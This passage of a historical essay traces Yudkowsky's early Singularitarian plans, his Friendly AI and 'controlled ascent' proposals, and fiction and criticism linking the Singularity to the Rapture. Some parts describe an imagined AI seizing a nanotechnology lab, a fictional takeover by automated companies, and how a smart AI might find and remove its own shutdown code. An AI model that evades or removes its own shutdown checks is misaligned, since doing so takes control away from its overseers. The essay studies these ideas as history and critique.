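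Another principle required members to treat the Singularity as "a natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event". Yudkowsky classed something people do by pressing a button as technology and something they do by chanting a spell as magic. Terence McKenna's attractor at the end of time would have failed this test. So would a new personal philosophy that claimed to raise people above the human level, because it involved no hardware. Yudkowsky similarly distinguished natural events, which happen because people make them happen, from destiny, which happens regardless. He considered the Singularity natural in this sense, so people had to work for it.

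He applied this rule more to what members said than to what they believed. Anyone who thought the Singularity was humanity's moral destiny, or the Christian Armageddon, was welcome "as long as you keep quiet about it". He said that anyone who actually wanted to bring about Armageddon should use the name Armageddonist. He expected the movement to attract "a lot of loonies" if it went public, and he worried that they would take over the word. The rule is good evidence that he knew how easily people heard the Singularity as prophecy. He was less careful about his own language, since another principle, Apotheosis, offered every human being endless growth and immortality.

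A third definition excluded people who wanted a private Singularity, such as someone who hoped to be the first mind copied into a computer and leave everyone else behind, or a researcher who would regard another team's success as a failure.

Among the descriptive principles, Nonsuppression mattered most for the question of speed. Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology would lead to a short global war, yet he opposed any attempt to ban or regulate it. He argued that enthusiasts for different technologies would waste their effort sabotaging one another, that a ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and that a law against nanotechnology would soon expand to cover AI. He compared suppression to trying "to steer a car by shooting out the tires". In terms of the arithmetic above, he was arguing that bans would not lower d, so people could improve the odds only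 by raising s.

Yudkowsky made an exception for nuclear weapons once they existed, and said he fully supported preventing their spread. So he thought governments could restrict a dangerous technology in some circumstances, and he had no detailed account of why development should always be harder to control than possession.

He was also willing to create a superintelligence on terms few outsiders would have accepted. He wrote that even if people knew any superintelligence would exterminate them, creating one might still be a goal all humanity could share, because dying to make something better was less pointless than dying of old age. He called this scenario the "Shiva-Singularity". He did not expect it, but his willingness to accept it explains why safety was not yet his first concern.

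### The Plan, step by step

Yudkowsky (2000) called *The Plan to Singularity* an "interventionist timeline" because it described how to change the future instead of predicting it. He had the idea before dawn on 28 April 1999, three weeks after his answer to Burkhead. He started from the last step, a seed AI, and worked backwards to work programmers could begin at once. A seed AI is a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself, then use its greater intelligence to redesign itself again.

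He thought a mind was too complicated for any single team to write, so he wanted to spread the work. His model was Linux, a free operating system whose source code anyone could read and improve, and around which an industry had grown. Volunteers would first help develop two free tools, a programming language called Flare and a general AI toolkit called Aicore. A company that wanted to analyse its cash flow, for instance, would write a module describing how cash flow behaves, and Aicore would supply the general skills of planning, noticing anomalies and learning from experience.

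Earlier AI companies had promised to replace human experts and had mostly failed. Yudkowsky deliberately proposed a more modest product, which he called "mundane AI", to help programmers find mistakes. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter, because people have a part of the brain devoted to vision but none devoted to computer code. He wrote that half of all capital spending in the United States went on information technology. He reasoned that if AI made software much cheaper to write, companies would adopt it to save money and would pay for improvements, which would bring the seed AI closer whether or not the companies cared about the Singularity.

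| Step | Purpose | Expected time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flare | A language in which programs can easily examine and annotate other programs | First public release within 6 to 12 months |
| Aicore One | A free AI toolkit that businesses would use | Ready for business in about 3 to 4 years |
| Self-optimising compiler | An AI that can read and rewrite any program, including its own | No date |
| Elisson | The seed AI itself | By 2010 |

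Yudkowsky doubted that the third step would be enough to start an intelligence explosion. A program that rewrites its own code could become extremely efficient without having any new ideas. He expected "a superbly optimized design" with perhaps a few interesting tricks, and thought that Elisson would also need a spark of creativity. He did not know how to supply it, but he hoped that an industry full of AI programmers would make the discovery more likely.

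The plan gave the most detail about the technology that was furthest from existing. Flare consisted of half a megabyte of private notes, with no finished design, and Aicore was "simply an idea". Yudkowsky apologised for committing "aggravated vaporware" (vaporware is software announced before it is made). He also admitted that no large group of users was likely within four years, which made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". To meet his deadline, he would have to fit the remaining steps into six years.

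In an October 1999 mailing-list message called *>H*, Yudkowsky described the day of the Singularity as he hoped it would go: "No fuss. No mess. No time to panic." (Yudkowsky, 1999). On 8 January 2008, a Singularity Institute borrows the world's spare computing power after telling the press, with much technical jargon, that it is testing an AI. At nine in the morning the program begins to rewrite itself. By ten it has taken over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the Institute's basement, by eleven its microscopic machines are spreading through the atmosphere, and at two in the afternoon the Singularity occurs.

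In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky dropped the idea of running the program across the internet, because that would attract protests and regulation. Instead, the Institute would quietly rent a supercomputer. If a government banned the work, the project could move to Australia or China, or go underground with anonymous programmers. He did not want a vote on the AI's goals, even among Singularitarians, because he considered choosing them an engineering question. Asked who should decide, he answered, "Well, me, of course," and then, more seriously, whoever understood the AI best. His nightmare was a board of directors that lost its nerve at the last moment and demanded unworkable safety rules.

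Only the people in the building could therefore affect whether and how the Singularity happened. It would come without warning to the other six billion or so, and the plan would have partly failed if they had found out and tried to influence it. Yudkowsky would have said that he was acting on their behalf, and he plainly meant to share the benefits with everyone. Unlike most writers in the Californian magazines, he discussed whether the public should have a say in what technologists built, and he concluded that it should not.

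### The race against nanotechnology

The hurry came from Yudkowsky's estimates of when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and no other breakthrough interfered. He put AI at 2020 and the copying of human minds into computers at 2040. He thought the chance of nanotechnology would reach 50% by 2010 or earlier, so AI had to gain at least ten years to come first. He thought this was possible because more money and people could easily speed up software development, whereas mind-copying was too far behind to catch up.

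He expected that, if nobody changed course, nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world. He argued that they would lack the built-in features of nuclear weapons that make war less likely, so governments would race to get them and use them first. He conceded that he found it "difficult to visualize the specific descent into chaos" and could not find a good account of the stages nanotechnology would go through. In case nanotechnology arrived before AI, he proposed designing survival stations in space and storing the research in Australia, where it might survive a nuclear war.

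The *Plan* has an appendix on how to make such choices, which he called navigation. A person lists the possible futures and multiplies the value of each by its probability if they take a given action. Adding up the results gives the value of the action:

value of A = Σ (probability of F, given A) × (value of F),

where the sum runs over all the futures F. In Yudkowsky's example, one action leads to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30% and to the Singularity with a probability of 50%. A second action changes these to 20% and 45%. He did not give values, but suppose that a Singularity counts as 1, a war as −1 and anything else as 0. The first action then scores 0.20 and the second 0.25, so the second is better although it makes a Singularity less likely.

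This arithmetic is about as far from the inevitability claim as anyone in the period got, since every probability in it depends on what people do. It also shows that a slower, safer course can be better than a faster one. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never used the arithmetic itself, only rough rules drawn from it, and in 2000 his numbers all supported moving quickly. They depended on a forecast about nanotechnology that turned out to be wrong. The self-copying machines he feared had not appeared by 2010 and still did not exist in the 2020s, when AI was advancing quickly.

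### Readers and donors

The plan needed publicity as well as programmers and money. The pages on spreading the Singularity as a meme list the people the *Plan* required: rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley, open-source programmers who believed in seed AI, company bosses who did not object to it, and supercomputer owners who would either believe in it or choose to ignore it. The list ends with things to avoid, including interference by politicians and "fad television programs about the Singularity".

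Yudkowsky planned to reach his audiences in order, starting with founders, donors, writers and very good programmers. He proposed to find them through Slashdot, the science-fiction magazines Analog and F&SF, and Mondo 2000, which had already stopped publishing in 1998. Once a respectable institute existed, it would try to convert Silicon Valley as a whole through articles in Wired and the help of celebrities such as Eric Raymond, the best-known advocate of open-source software. The general public came last, and he thought it might be best if the Singularity never became a matter of public policy. He considered one step of the technical timeline unnecessary and possibly harmful, but kept it mostly so that the movement could talk to Wired about it.

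He estimated that at least a thousand people had to read an article for one of them to help. Wired sold about 300,000 copies in 1996, so at that rate an article read by every buyer would have brought in at most 300 helpers. He hoped that the rate would be about ten times higher among readers already comfortable with advanced technology.

He also planned to introduce the public to these ideas in stages. A magazine article would mention AI and nanotechnology and appeal to the reader's wish to improve the world. Interested readers could follow a link to a website with stronger material, and then go on to the technical pages. The first article might leave out the part about taking the solar system apart molecule by molecule, as long as readers who learned of it later would not feel lied to. This rule was fairly scrupulous for a recruiter, but it let him postpone the facts most likely to put people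 off.

Yudkowsky looked for money from people who had grown rich in the internet boom. He thought about $100,000 would start the work, $300,000 would keep it going for three years, and between $100 million and $1 billion should definitely be enough for the Institute to reach the Singularity. He did not expect much from small donors, because charities usually get 80% of their funds from a few large ones. He wanted the Institute to become the favourite charity of "every technomillionaire", and imagined Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Netscape, offering ten million dollars. Raymond had just discovered that his 0.3% of a Linux company was worth $36 million. Yudkowsky doubted that such valuations would last five years, and the Nasdaq peaked ten weeks after he published the *Plan*.

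The movement borrowed the dot-com era's methods as well as its optimism. Yudkowsky wanted to develop AI in "internet time", give the core software away and let an industry grow around it. Unlike most entrepreneurs, he refused venture capital, because investors would want a proprietary product and he was trying to bring about what he called "the end of the human condition", with any profits as a side effect.

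### The Institute and the turn to safety

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was founded as a charity in July 2000, with initial funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins. It soon abandoned much of the plan that had called for its creation. In a note he added to the *Plan*, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the Institute did not currently intend to work in the open. He now thought he understood seed AI better, so a small private team would build one in three stages. In theory this saved time and money, but it also removed most of the jobs that volunteers could have done and the independent check that open work would have provided.

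A more important change followed within a year. In his April 2001 revision of the *Principles*, Yudkowsky still called it "probably true" that superintelligent minds would be ethical, but he did not know whether their ethics would look like kindness to human beings, so their builders had to make them kind.

In June 2001 he published a nearly book-length account of how to do this, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). By "Friendly AI" he meant an AI that helps people and does not harm them, and continues to do so however intelligent it becomes. He compared the problem to building a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers as expected will use it, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them in heavy trucks. He argued that AI designers, like the engineer, should assume a program that becomes superintelligent within weeks or hours, can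 rewrite any part of itself and cannot be switched off, so they would have to "get it right the first time".

He rejected the obvious solution, a list of unbreakable rules, because nobody can anticipate every case. An AI asked to settle a mathematical conjecture, for example, might turn the solar system into computers to work on it, and there might be no rule against doing so. He therefore distinguished between what an AI believes is good, its ability to learn more about what is good, and its wish to learn. He considered the wish the most important because an AI that has it can correct its programmers' mistakes. He wrote, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," because he thought no restraint would hold for long without that wish.

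One of his proposals, "controlled ascent", shows how this was supposed to work in practice. The program counts the improvements it has made to itself since its programmers last checked it:

- At 50,000, about fifty normal days' worth, further improvement becomes slightly undesirable to the AI. It stops and calls the programmers.
- At 51,000, further improvement becomes highly undesirable, and the AI saves its state and shuts itself down.
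- At 51,050, a simple piece of code outside the AI's goals shuts it down anyway.

The last stage works only on a program too simple to notice it. A more intelligent one could find the code and remove it, so it must have a reason to keep the check. The reason is that too much growth without outside guidance may ruin its goals. Yudkowsky called the simple version makeshift but thought every self-improving program should have it. An obvious gap is that the counter records how many changes the AI has made but not how much each one matters, so a brilliant change would count the same as a trivial one.

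He still did not advocate slowing down. He argued that more computing power makes an AI easier to build, until any good programmer can do it or someone does it by accident, but no easier to make Friendly. The longer people wait, the more likely the first builder is to be someone who does not understand the problem. He concluded that the best time to create a Friendly AI was shortly after computers became fast enough.

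For similar reasons, Yudkowsky opposed regulation. A law can require a feature that inspectors can see, but he doubted they could verify that an AI had the right kind of goals, and he expected Congress to demand the unbreakable rules that would not work. He was harder on Bill Joy, who had asked people to give up the most dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky wrote that "we" could not decide this because humanity was not united enough, and that anyone who disagreed should first get the whole world to give up nuclear weapons. He proposed instead choosing the technology one prefers and speeding it up.

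The case for moving quickly depended on safety adding little work. Yudkowsky expected that making an AI Friendly would take at most a tenth of the programming needed for the rest of it, so a careful team would lose little time to a careless one, but he had no finished AI to judge from. If safety took as much work as everything else, Vinge's argument from 1993 would apply, and competition would favour the teams that left it out. Yudkowsky himself saw this danger in a world with so much computing power that crude methods worked, and wrote that humanity might then survive ten leading projects, but not a hundred.

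Yudkowsky later disowned much of this. He moved the *Principles* to a part of his website labelled "obsolete". In blog posts from 2008, he examined his early mistakes at length and recognised that if his original project had worked, it might have killed everyone.

### What existed by 2005

By its first target date, the movement had produced a charity, a mailing list called SL4 and a collection of papers. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a Friendly AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. This was a clearer goal than any in the *Plan*, but it was not a program. Nobody had finished Flare, no industry had formed around Aicore, and there was no seed AI. The Institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005, still hoping to interest the wealthy people the *Plan* had been written for.

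Its supporters had not settled Burkhead's question either. Gordon Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0*, an undated guide that takes Friendly AI for granted, tells newcomers to care about the Singularity "because it is what is going to happen". Worley wrote that Singularitarians considered it inevitable and therefore concentrated on making it safe. He also reported that most of them thought that if it had not occurred by 2030, a disaster had probably prevented it. He seems to have meant what Yudkowsky meant in 1999, that the Singularity would come unless something destroyed the world first. Worley treated inevitability as a reason to get to work, and hoped that some reader would "help code the Seed AI rather than die a starving artist in some gutter".

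The word "Singularitarian" soon lost its activist meaning. Kurzweil called a chapter of his 2005 book "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", and defined the term as someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life. Other writers used it for anyone who predicted the Singularity, which was roughly how Mark Plus had first used it. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that those who still meant to build the Singularity should call themselves the "Elder Singularitarians".

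## "The Rapture for nerds": satire, science fiction and the comparison with religion, 1998 to 2008

The best-known joke about the Singularity comes from Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), in which a character calls it "the Rapture for nerds". The novel was already in print when Yudkowsky asked Singularitarians to keep any talk of Armageddon to themselves. Novelists, journalists and engineers repeated the joke for years, and for many people it was the main thing they knew about the Singularity.

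The joke depends on belief in the Rapture, which is common in the United States and much less familiar elsewhere. Many American evangelicals expect Christ to take all true believers, living and dead, up from the earth without warning. They believe everyone else will then live through years of war and disaster before he returns to rule for a thousand years. The belief is based mainly on a biblical passage in which Paul tells the Thessalonians that believers will meet the Lord in the clouds. An Anglo-Irish preacher, John Nelson Darby, worked out the full sequence in the 1830s, and most churches have never taught it. In a book extract on the bookseller Powell's website, Jaron Lanier recalls the Rapture paintings that hung in gas stations in the rural New Mexico of his childhood. They usually showed cars crashing because their virtuous drivers had vanished.

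Few American readers needed to have the Rapture explained. *On our way to the technorapture* (Williams, 1999), a review for the business magazine Red Herring, cites a 1980s poll in which 39 per cent of Americans agreed with two television preachers that nuclear war was inevitable and that the Rapture would follow.

### Insiders made the joke first

MacLeod's wording was "for nerds", according to both the SF Encyclopedia and a 1999 review by the statistician Cosma Shalizi. People later changed it to "of the nerds" or "of the geeks" and usually credited him with those versions too. He may not have invented the phrase. In the online discussion *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), the novelist Charles Stross, a friend of MacLeod's, reported that MacLeod said he had picked it up elsewhere, though Stross could not remember where.

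The comparison was older, and enthusiasts made it about themselves. Anders Sandberg's *Transhuman Page* quotes a humorous dictionary called Godling's Glossary, which defines the Singularity as "The Techno-Rapture" and as a black hole in the Extropian worldview. The page has no date, but Yudkowsky mentioned the glossary to the Extropians' list in December 1996. In September 1997 Damien Sullivan called the list's keenest members "the Rapturists". When they asked for ideas on how to spread the word, he warned them that most people would find their story horrifying. Yudkowsky wrote that he would happily step into another reality, and Sullivan answered that stepping in was different from "being sucked up".

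The joke began as teasing among people who mostly took the Singularity seriously. MacLeod then gave it to a character who hated the idea.

### MacLeod's posthumans

Fiction about superhuman minds is hard to write. Sullivan (2005), in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, a message to a science-fiction newsgroup, recalls that the editor John Campbell once turned down a story by Vinge about a human being with enhanced intelligence, telling Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write it. Novelists have got round this by stopping before the Singularity, skipping over it, or telling it through characters who stay recognisably human.

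MacLeod set his story long after the singularity. His Outwarders copied their minds into computers, built a wormhole near Jupiter, went mad and fell into the planet. Their descendants are now recovering. Thirty billion people live in a socialist utopia whose philosophy, the true knowledge, holds that might makes right. The Cassini Division, a military force that guards them, is planning to strike first against an enemy whose aims it cannot understand (Glenn, 2020, *Diamond Age 75 (53)*).

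Ellen May Ngwethu, the heroine, belongs to this force and makes the joke. She believes a copied mind is a program without consciousness, so she thinks destroying the posthumans would be no worse than erasing software. But she is wrong. Sullivan pointed out that the nerds in the book "turned out to be *right*", because they had their Rapture and were still conscious afterwards. Ellen wipes them out by bombarding them with comets. Shalizi (1999), in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, could not say whether she was the saviour of the human race, the biggest mass murderer in history, or both.

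In the novel, the line expresses a soldier's contempt for the people she is mocking, which makes it easier for her to kill them. People who quote it as MacLeod's own verdict miss this. MacLeod also did not treat the Singularity as the end of human choices, since the whole plot concerns what ordinary people should do about it.

He could write that plot only by making his superhumans weak. One reader asked the newsgroup why hostile posthumans would leave themselves open to such a crude attack. Sullivan suggested that these were not the minds that had built the wormhole, and that they might have been short of energy and metals. That defence is reasonable, but it implies that a superintelligence at full strength would probably have won.

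### Stross's runaway companies

Stross published *Accelerando* as nine linked stories in the magazine Asimov's Science Fiction from 2001 to 2004, and as a book in 2005. It follows three generations of one family through the Singularity. In the first story, Manfred Macx lives in a near future much like the dot-com era. He gives his inventions away and lives on gifts from the grateful people he makes rich. He also helps a group of lobsters, whose nervous systems researchers have copied into software, get away from humanity. His daughter Amber settles near Jupiter, and her copy then travels to another star in a spacecraft the size of a drinks can. By the time the copy returns, machines are taking the inner planets apart to build computers around the sun.

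On the voyage, the starship's passengers, who are copied minds, argue about whether the Singularity has happened yet. One dates it to 1969, when the first computers on the network that became the internet exchanged data. Another calls the idea Christian mysticism recycled for atheists. The passengers' own situation shows the reader that a person might live through the Singularity without noticing when it arrived.

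In the most original part of the book, the successors of automated companies take over. Manfred sets up companies that consist only of software and own one another in long chains. Their successors trade faster than any person can follow and develop an economy in which a human mind can compete only by giving up most of what makes it human. The remaining humans flee, first to Saturn and later out of the solar system. Nobody planned this outcome, although thousands of clever people worked to bring about each step. Vinge had argued that competition would drive technology forward even if everyone feared it, and Stross imagined how that might feel to people who did not fear it until it was too late.

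*Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, a later essay, argues that people who expect a gradual transition tend to picture only its early years, when events are still comprehensible. Stross's novel continues past that point, and its later chapters are much less comfortable, even though the change takes decades and some of the human characters survive.

Charles Stross was impatient with writers who used the idea lazily. Canavan (2008) quotes his complaint that the Singularity, like nanotechnology, had become "a substitute for magic pixie dust that could do anything". But when he and Cory Doctorow published the comic novel *The Rapture of the Nerds* in 2012, he told readers that uploading into an AI heaven would be "kind of cool" and called himself "a skeptic, not a hater". Doctorow said parts of the Singularity story excited him as much as they excited its most ardent promoters.

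Sullivan thought it was not a coincidence that several of these writers were Scottish. MacLeod, Stross and their friend Iain Banks were to some extent heirs to a Marxist materialism, which treats human beings as physical systems like any other. Someone who thinks this way needs no mysticism to believe that people could copy or improve a mind. On this view, the premise of the novels comes from a tradition that was hostile to religion.

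### An unprinted magazine and a talk in San Francisco

In December 2002 Stross told the Extropians' mailing list that Whole Earth, the magazine that had printed Vinge's essay, was devoting its spring issue to the Singularity. The editors had invited him, Vinge, Doctorow, Lanier and the novelist Bruce Sterling, among others. He called the issue "a sledgehammer assault on the barricades of ignorance".

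The issue never went to press. In July, Langford (2003) reported in *Runcible Ansible* that the magazine had run out of money, was asking readers to help pay the printing bill, and had put extracts online to tempt them. In January 2004, Brockerhoff passed on the news that Whole Earth had ceased publication. According to ruk.ca's *What happened to Whole Earth?*, some of the articles survived as files on the magazine's website.

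Doctorow called his essay "Rapture of the Geeks". Stross wrote about the "panopticon singularity", which he named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. The fall in prices that Kurzweil charted also applies to cameras, sensors and storage, so a government could watch everyone long before anybody built a thinking machine. Such surveillance raises an ordinary political question about what the police may do.

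Doctorow kept returning to the religious comparison. He began *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, his interview with Kurzweil for *Asimov's*, by admitting that he could not tell whether the Singularity was "a technical belief system or a spiritual one". Two years later, in *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights*, Doctorow (2007) offered a literary explanation, arguing that science fiction is always about the present, even when its writers sincerely mean to predict. Asimov's *Foundation* stories, for example, read like Roosevelt's New Deal carried out across a galaxy. If he was right, a future in which everything gets faster and cheaper until people no longer die is roughly what one would expect from people who had spent the 1990s in the computer business.

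The Long Now Foundation (2004) hosted Sterling's talk, "The Singularity: Your Future as a Black Hole", in June 2004. Stewart Brand had helped to set up the foundation to encourage thinking about the next ten thousand years. In his notice of the talk, Brand explained that the subject mattered to the group because people assumed rapid technological change would soon make the world unrecognisable, and so thought planning far ahead must be either impossible or irrelevant. Bostrom had made nearly the same complaint about the prediction horizon in 1998.

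LearnOutLoud's *Bruce Sterling on The Singularity* describes Sterling's 75-minute talk as treating runaway technology both as a real threat and as "a fond fantasy worth cruel dismemberment". ArtLung's *Science Fiction Definition via Bruce Sterling* has him saying that a Singularity makes an excellent setting for a novel but very little sense otherwise. A writer can put any marvel into a landscape and explain that a Singularity blew through. This is the same device as Stross's pixie dust, which both men knew as science fiction writers.

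### The engineers' magazine

IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the main professional society for electrical engineers, published a special report on the Singularity in June 2008. Many of the magazine's readers designed the chips on which Kurzweil's forecasts depended. In the opening essay, *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editor Glenn Zorpette wrote that people have always longed to escape death, and that this was why some called the Singularity "the rapture of the geeks". He complained that science journalists were far too respectful of the idea because its supporters had impressive achievements, though usually in other fields.

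Zorpette asked why a mere journalist should question Kurzweil's belief that some people alive in 2008 would live indefinitely. His answer, "Because we all know it's wrong," was not an argument, but he also gave better reasons. He thought the believers extrapolated carelessly and knew too little neuroscience, and he noticed that they always predicted the great advances would come just soon enough to save them.

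Kurzweil's and Vinge's ages give at best loose support to the suspicion that they placed the Singularity just within their own lifetimes. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, his predicted date, and would need a good deal of life extension to reach it. Vinge would have been 85 or 86 in 2030, the end of his range. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI and found no tendency for forecasters to place it just within their own lifetimes.

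Zorpette also conceded much more than his tone suggests. He wrote that the brain is a kind of computer, that most philosophers who had considered the matter thought a machine could reproduce all its functions, and that "It's a matter of time." He objected to the dates and to uploading. Two of his contributors, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, agreed with him in *Can Machines Be Conscious?* (2008), where they answered yes, eventually, though perhaps not in the way that popular scenarios imagined.

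Zorpette treated consciousness as central to every version of the Singularity, which made the idea look more mystical than it had to be. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on whether the machines are conscious. The report's other contributors included Robin Hanson on economics and the physicist Richard Jones on nanotechnology. Vinge had the last word. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity* quotes him as still thinking the change might take only hours and comparing it with the rise of human beings, who transformed their surroundings far faster than other animals could.

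By then the joke was common. The blogger Nicholas Carr attributed it to "snarky unbelievers" in Rough Type's *What we talk about when we talk about singularity*, and in October Richard Dooling used a version of it as the title of his book *Rapture for the Geeks* (Penguin Random House, 2008). The novelist Rudy Rucker disliked the joke. He told Gizmodo in *Kiss My Singularity, Says Author Rudy Rucker* that it was "a defensive move", a way to dismiss the idea by sneering at the people who held it.

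### What the scholars compared

Historians and scholars of religion made the comparison more carefully. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), David Noble argued that Western inventors had long hoped to recover the perfection that Adam lost in Eden, and he traced this hope from medieval monks through Francis Bacon to the builders of atomic weapons, spacecraft and artificial intelligence. In *TechGnosis* (1998), Erik Davis looked at the Gnostics of late antiquity, who saw the material world as a prison from which secret knowledge could free the spirit. He found similar ideas among hackers and Extropians who wanted to leave the body behind.

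Robert Geraci focused on artificial intelligence. In a 2008 article and a book, *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he compared Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writers who felt out of place in a corrupt world. Those writers expected God to replace it with a perfect one and give the faithful purified bodies so they could live there. Geraci saw parallels in Moravec's and Kurzweil's visions of a future world made of computation and of minds freed from flesh.

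The resemblances are real, but they are much closer for some versions of the Singularity than for others.

| Shared feature | In Rapture belief | In writing about the Singularity | Where it fits badly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A transformed world | God makes a new heaven and earth | Machines turn planets into computers | Good expected a powerful machine, not a new cosmos |
| New bodies | The dead rise and never die again | People copy their minds into machines | An intelligence explosion needs no copied minds |
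| An appointed time | Soon, though most preachers avoid naming a day | 2045 for Kurzweil, 2005 to 2030 for Vinge | Vinge allowed that it might never happen |
| An elect | The saved leave and the rest suffer | Those who survive long enough, or can pay | Yudkowsky's rules excluded anyone who wanted a private Singularity |

Kurzweil and Moravec match nearly every row, while Good matches almost none. The timescale is perhaps the most striking parallel. Hal Lindsey, whose books did most to popularise the Rapture after 1970, claimed that the predicted events would come within a generation, as Cole-Turner notes in *The Singularity and the Rapture*. A generation is close enough to matter to readers but too far away for anyone to check the forecast soon.

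### Descent, needs and truth

Critics who call the Singularity a religion may mean that the idea descends from religion, that it meets the same needs, or that it is false. They often argue for one of these claims but write as if they had established another.

Noble makes a good case that Western technology in general has religious roots, but his argument is weaker here because it also covers inventions that worked. If the hope of undoing the Fall helped inspire both rockets and thinking machines, we can't use it to predict which will succeed. Some borrowings were direct. McKenna took part of his scheme from a Jesuit, and Broderick described the Singularity as "neither Apocalypse nor Parousia but some secular mix of both" (the Parousia is the Second Coming). But Good and Vinge used no religious premises. In December 1996 Yudkowsky told the list that his views came from his own experience of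 greater and lesser intelligence, and "not from the tradition of the Apocalypse". His sincerity doesn't settle the question, since a person can absorb a story without knowing it.

The claim about needs is easier to support, because Brin and Vinge had both admitted in 1998 that their own hopes might be influencing them. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), an email interview, More warned that people who want salvation were likely to hijack the concept. Kurzweil suggested in reply that people might have an inborn longing for salvation so that they could anticipate the Singularity, in which case religion had done the hijacking. The reply was ingenious, but he gave no evidence for it, and a believer in any faith could make the same claim about that faith.

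Showing that people believe in the Singularity because it meets their needs, whether or not it is true, makes their belief worthless as evidence but leaves every other argument unaffected. Suppose that someone who has never met an enthusiast gives the Singularity a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. She then learns that many intelligent people believe in it. If she thinks they would be three times as likely to believe it if it were true as if it were false, her odds rise to 3 to 9, a chance of 25%. If a critic then persuades her that these people long for immortality and would believe it just as readily if it were false, she should go back to 10%, but she has no reason to go down to zero.

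The third claim, that the Singularity will not happen, therefore needs evidence about machines and the people who build them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised an objection of this kind in his essay *The Singularity Is Far*. He accepted that physical limits were distant but saw progress as a few fragile victories over malice, stupidity and greed, any of which might still end it. Hanson's question about how quickly improvements get harder is another, and neither objection depends on the comparison with religion.

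In a passage quoted by The Fortnightly Review (2010), Lanier compared the Singularity to the Rapture on the grounds that the living can never verify either. This is a serious point about uploading, because an observer has no agreed way to check a copied mind's claim that it is conscious. Ellen's mistake in *The Cassini Division* shows how much could depend on the answer. But the argument fails for the intelligence explosion, because engineers will be able to measure it if machines begin to design better machines at an increasing rate.

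Later events showed that the joke was a poor forecast. Around 2014, Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* called the Singularity "nothing more, or less, than the rapture for nerds". Its evidence included the famous failed predictions of early AI researchers and the novelist Ramez Naam's opinion that engineers were only building "better and better specialized systems". Within ten years, a single language model could write programs, discuss poetry and pass professional examinations. This doesn't prove that a Singularity will follow, but the article's best evidence no longer held, and readers could not have foreseen that from the comparison with religion. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complained that such labels had made a debate about the risks of AI look illegitimate before anyone had examined the arguments.

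### Believers who work

The Rapture joke fits some enthusiasts well, because the Rapture comes to people who have done nothing to cause it. More coined the name "Passive Singularitarians" for people who treated the Singularity as "an inevitable result of the work of others". He said that a distressing number of advocates of longer life did not exercise or eat properly, because they expected medicine to cure ageing in time. The journalist Alex Heard had met a couple who, according to Williams, meant to eat all the red meat they wanted, since they would be surprised if science failed to defeat ageing within 25 years.

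Kurzweil told More that he shared More's dislike of passivity, but in the same reply he called halting progress "essentially impossible" and compared laws and ethical objections to stones in a river. Yudkowsky thought the second attitude was Kurzweil's real one. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) told the SL4 list that whenever he raised the idea of influencing the Singularity, Kurzweil responded with "blank incomprehension". This was a rival's impression, and Kurzweil did write about dangers and safeguards. But the impression is consistent with his advice to readers to stay healthy and wait.

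Yudkowsky had faced the charge of passivity himself in 1996, when a critic on the Extropians' list said that the Singularity had all the marks of an idea that leads to cults and idleness. He replied that he wanted people to make superhuman minds as soon as possible, and asked, "how do we get from there to inactivity?" But in the same message he divided all problems into those that people must solve before the Singularity and those they should leave for afterwards, including whether the Singularity was a good thing at all. He worked hard on the first group. His attitude to everything after the Singularity was close to a believer's, and he told everyone to stop discussing the second group because the new minds would "solve it in seconds".

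Hard work does not by itself distinguish a technical project from a religious one, since some believers in the Rapture work too. Heard went to Mississippi to meet Clyde Lott, a Pentecostal cattle breeder who was trying to produce the perfect red heifer that the Book of Numbers requires as a sacrifice. Lott and a rabbi from Israel wanted it for a rebuilt Temple in Jerusalem, which many fundamentalists think must come before Christ returns. In the nineteenth century, many American Protestants believed that Christ would return only after people had built a just society, and this led them to campaign against slavery and drink. Burkhead (1996), in *More on the Fight Against Entropy!*, predicted a new church whose members would use technology to bring about the Apocalypse. In *The Cult of Kurzweil*, a LessWrong discussion, a participant attributed a gentler version to the architect Paolo Soleri,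 who thought of God and the Rapture as a possible future that people have a duty to create.

Lott's heifer would fulfil a condition and God would do the rest, whereas a programmer whose seed AI worked would have caused the result, and a different design would have caused a different one. By 2001 Yudkowsky believed that a careless builder could ruin everything, a possibility that Lindsey's timetable did not include. For everyone outside Yudkowsky's institute, though, his plan would have resembled the Rapture more closely than anything Kurzweil proposed did, since the Singularity would have come without warning and without their involvement.

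## Conferences, hip audiences and the passing of 2012, 2005 to 2013

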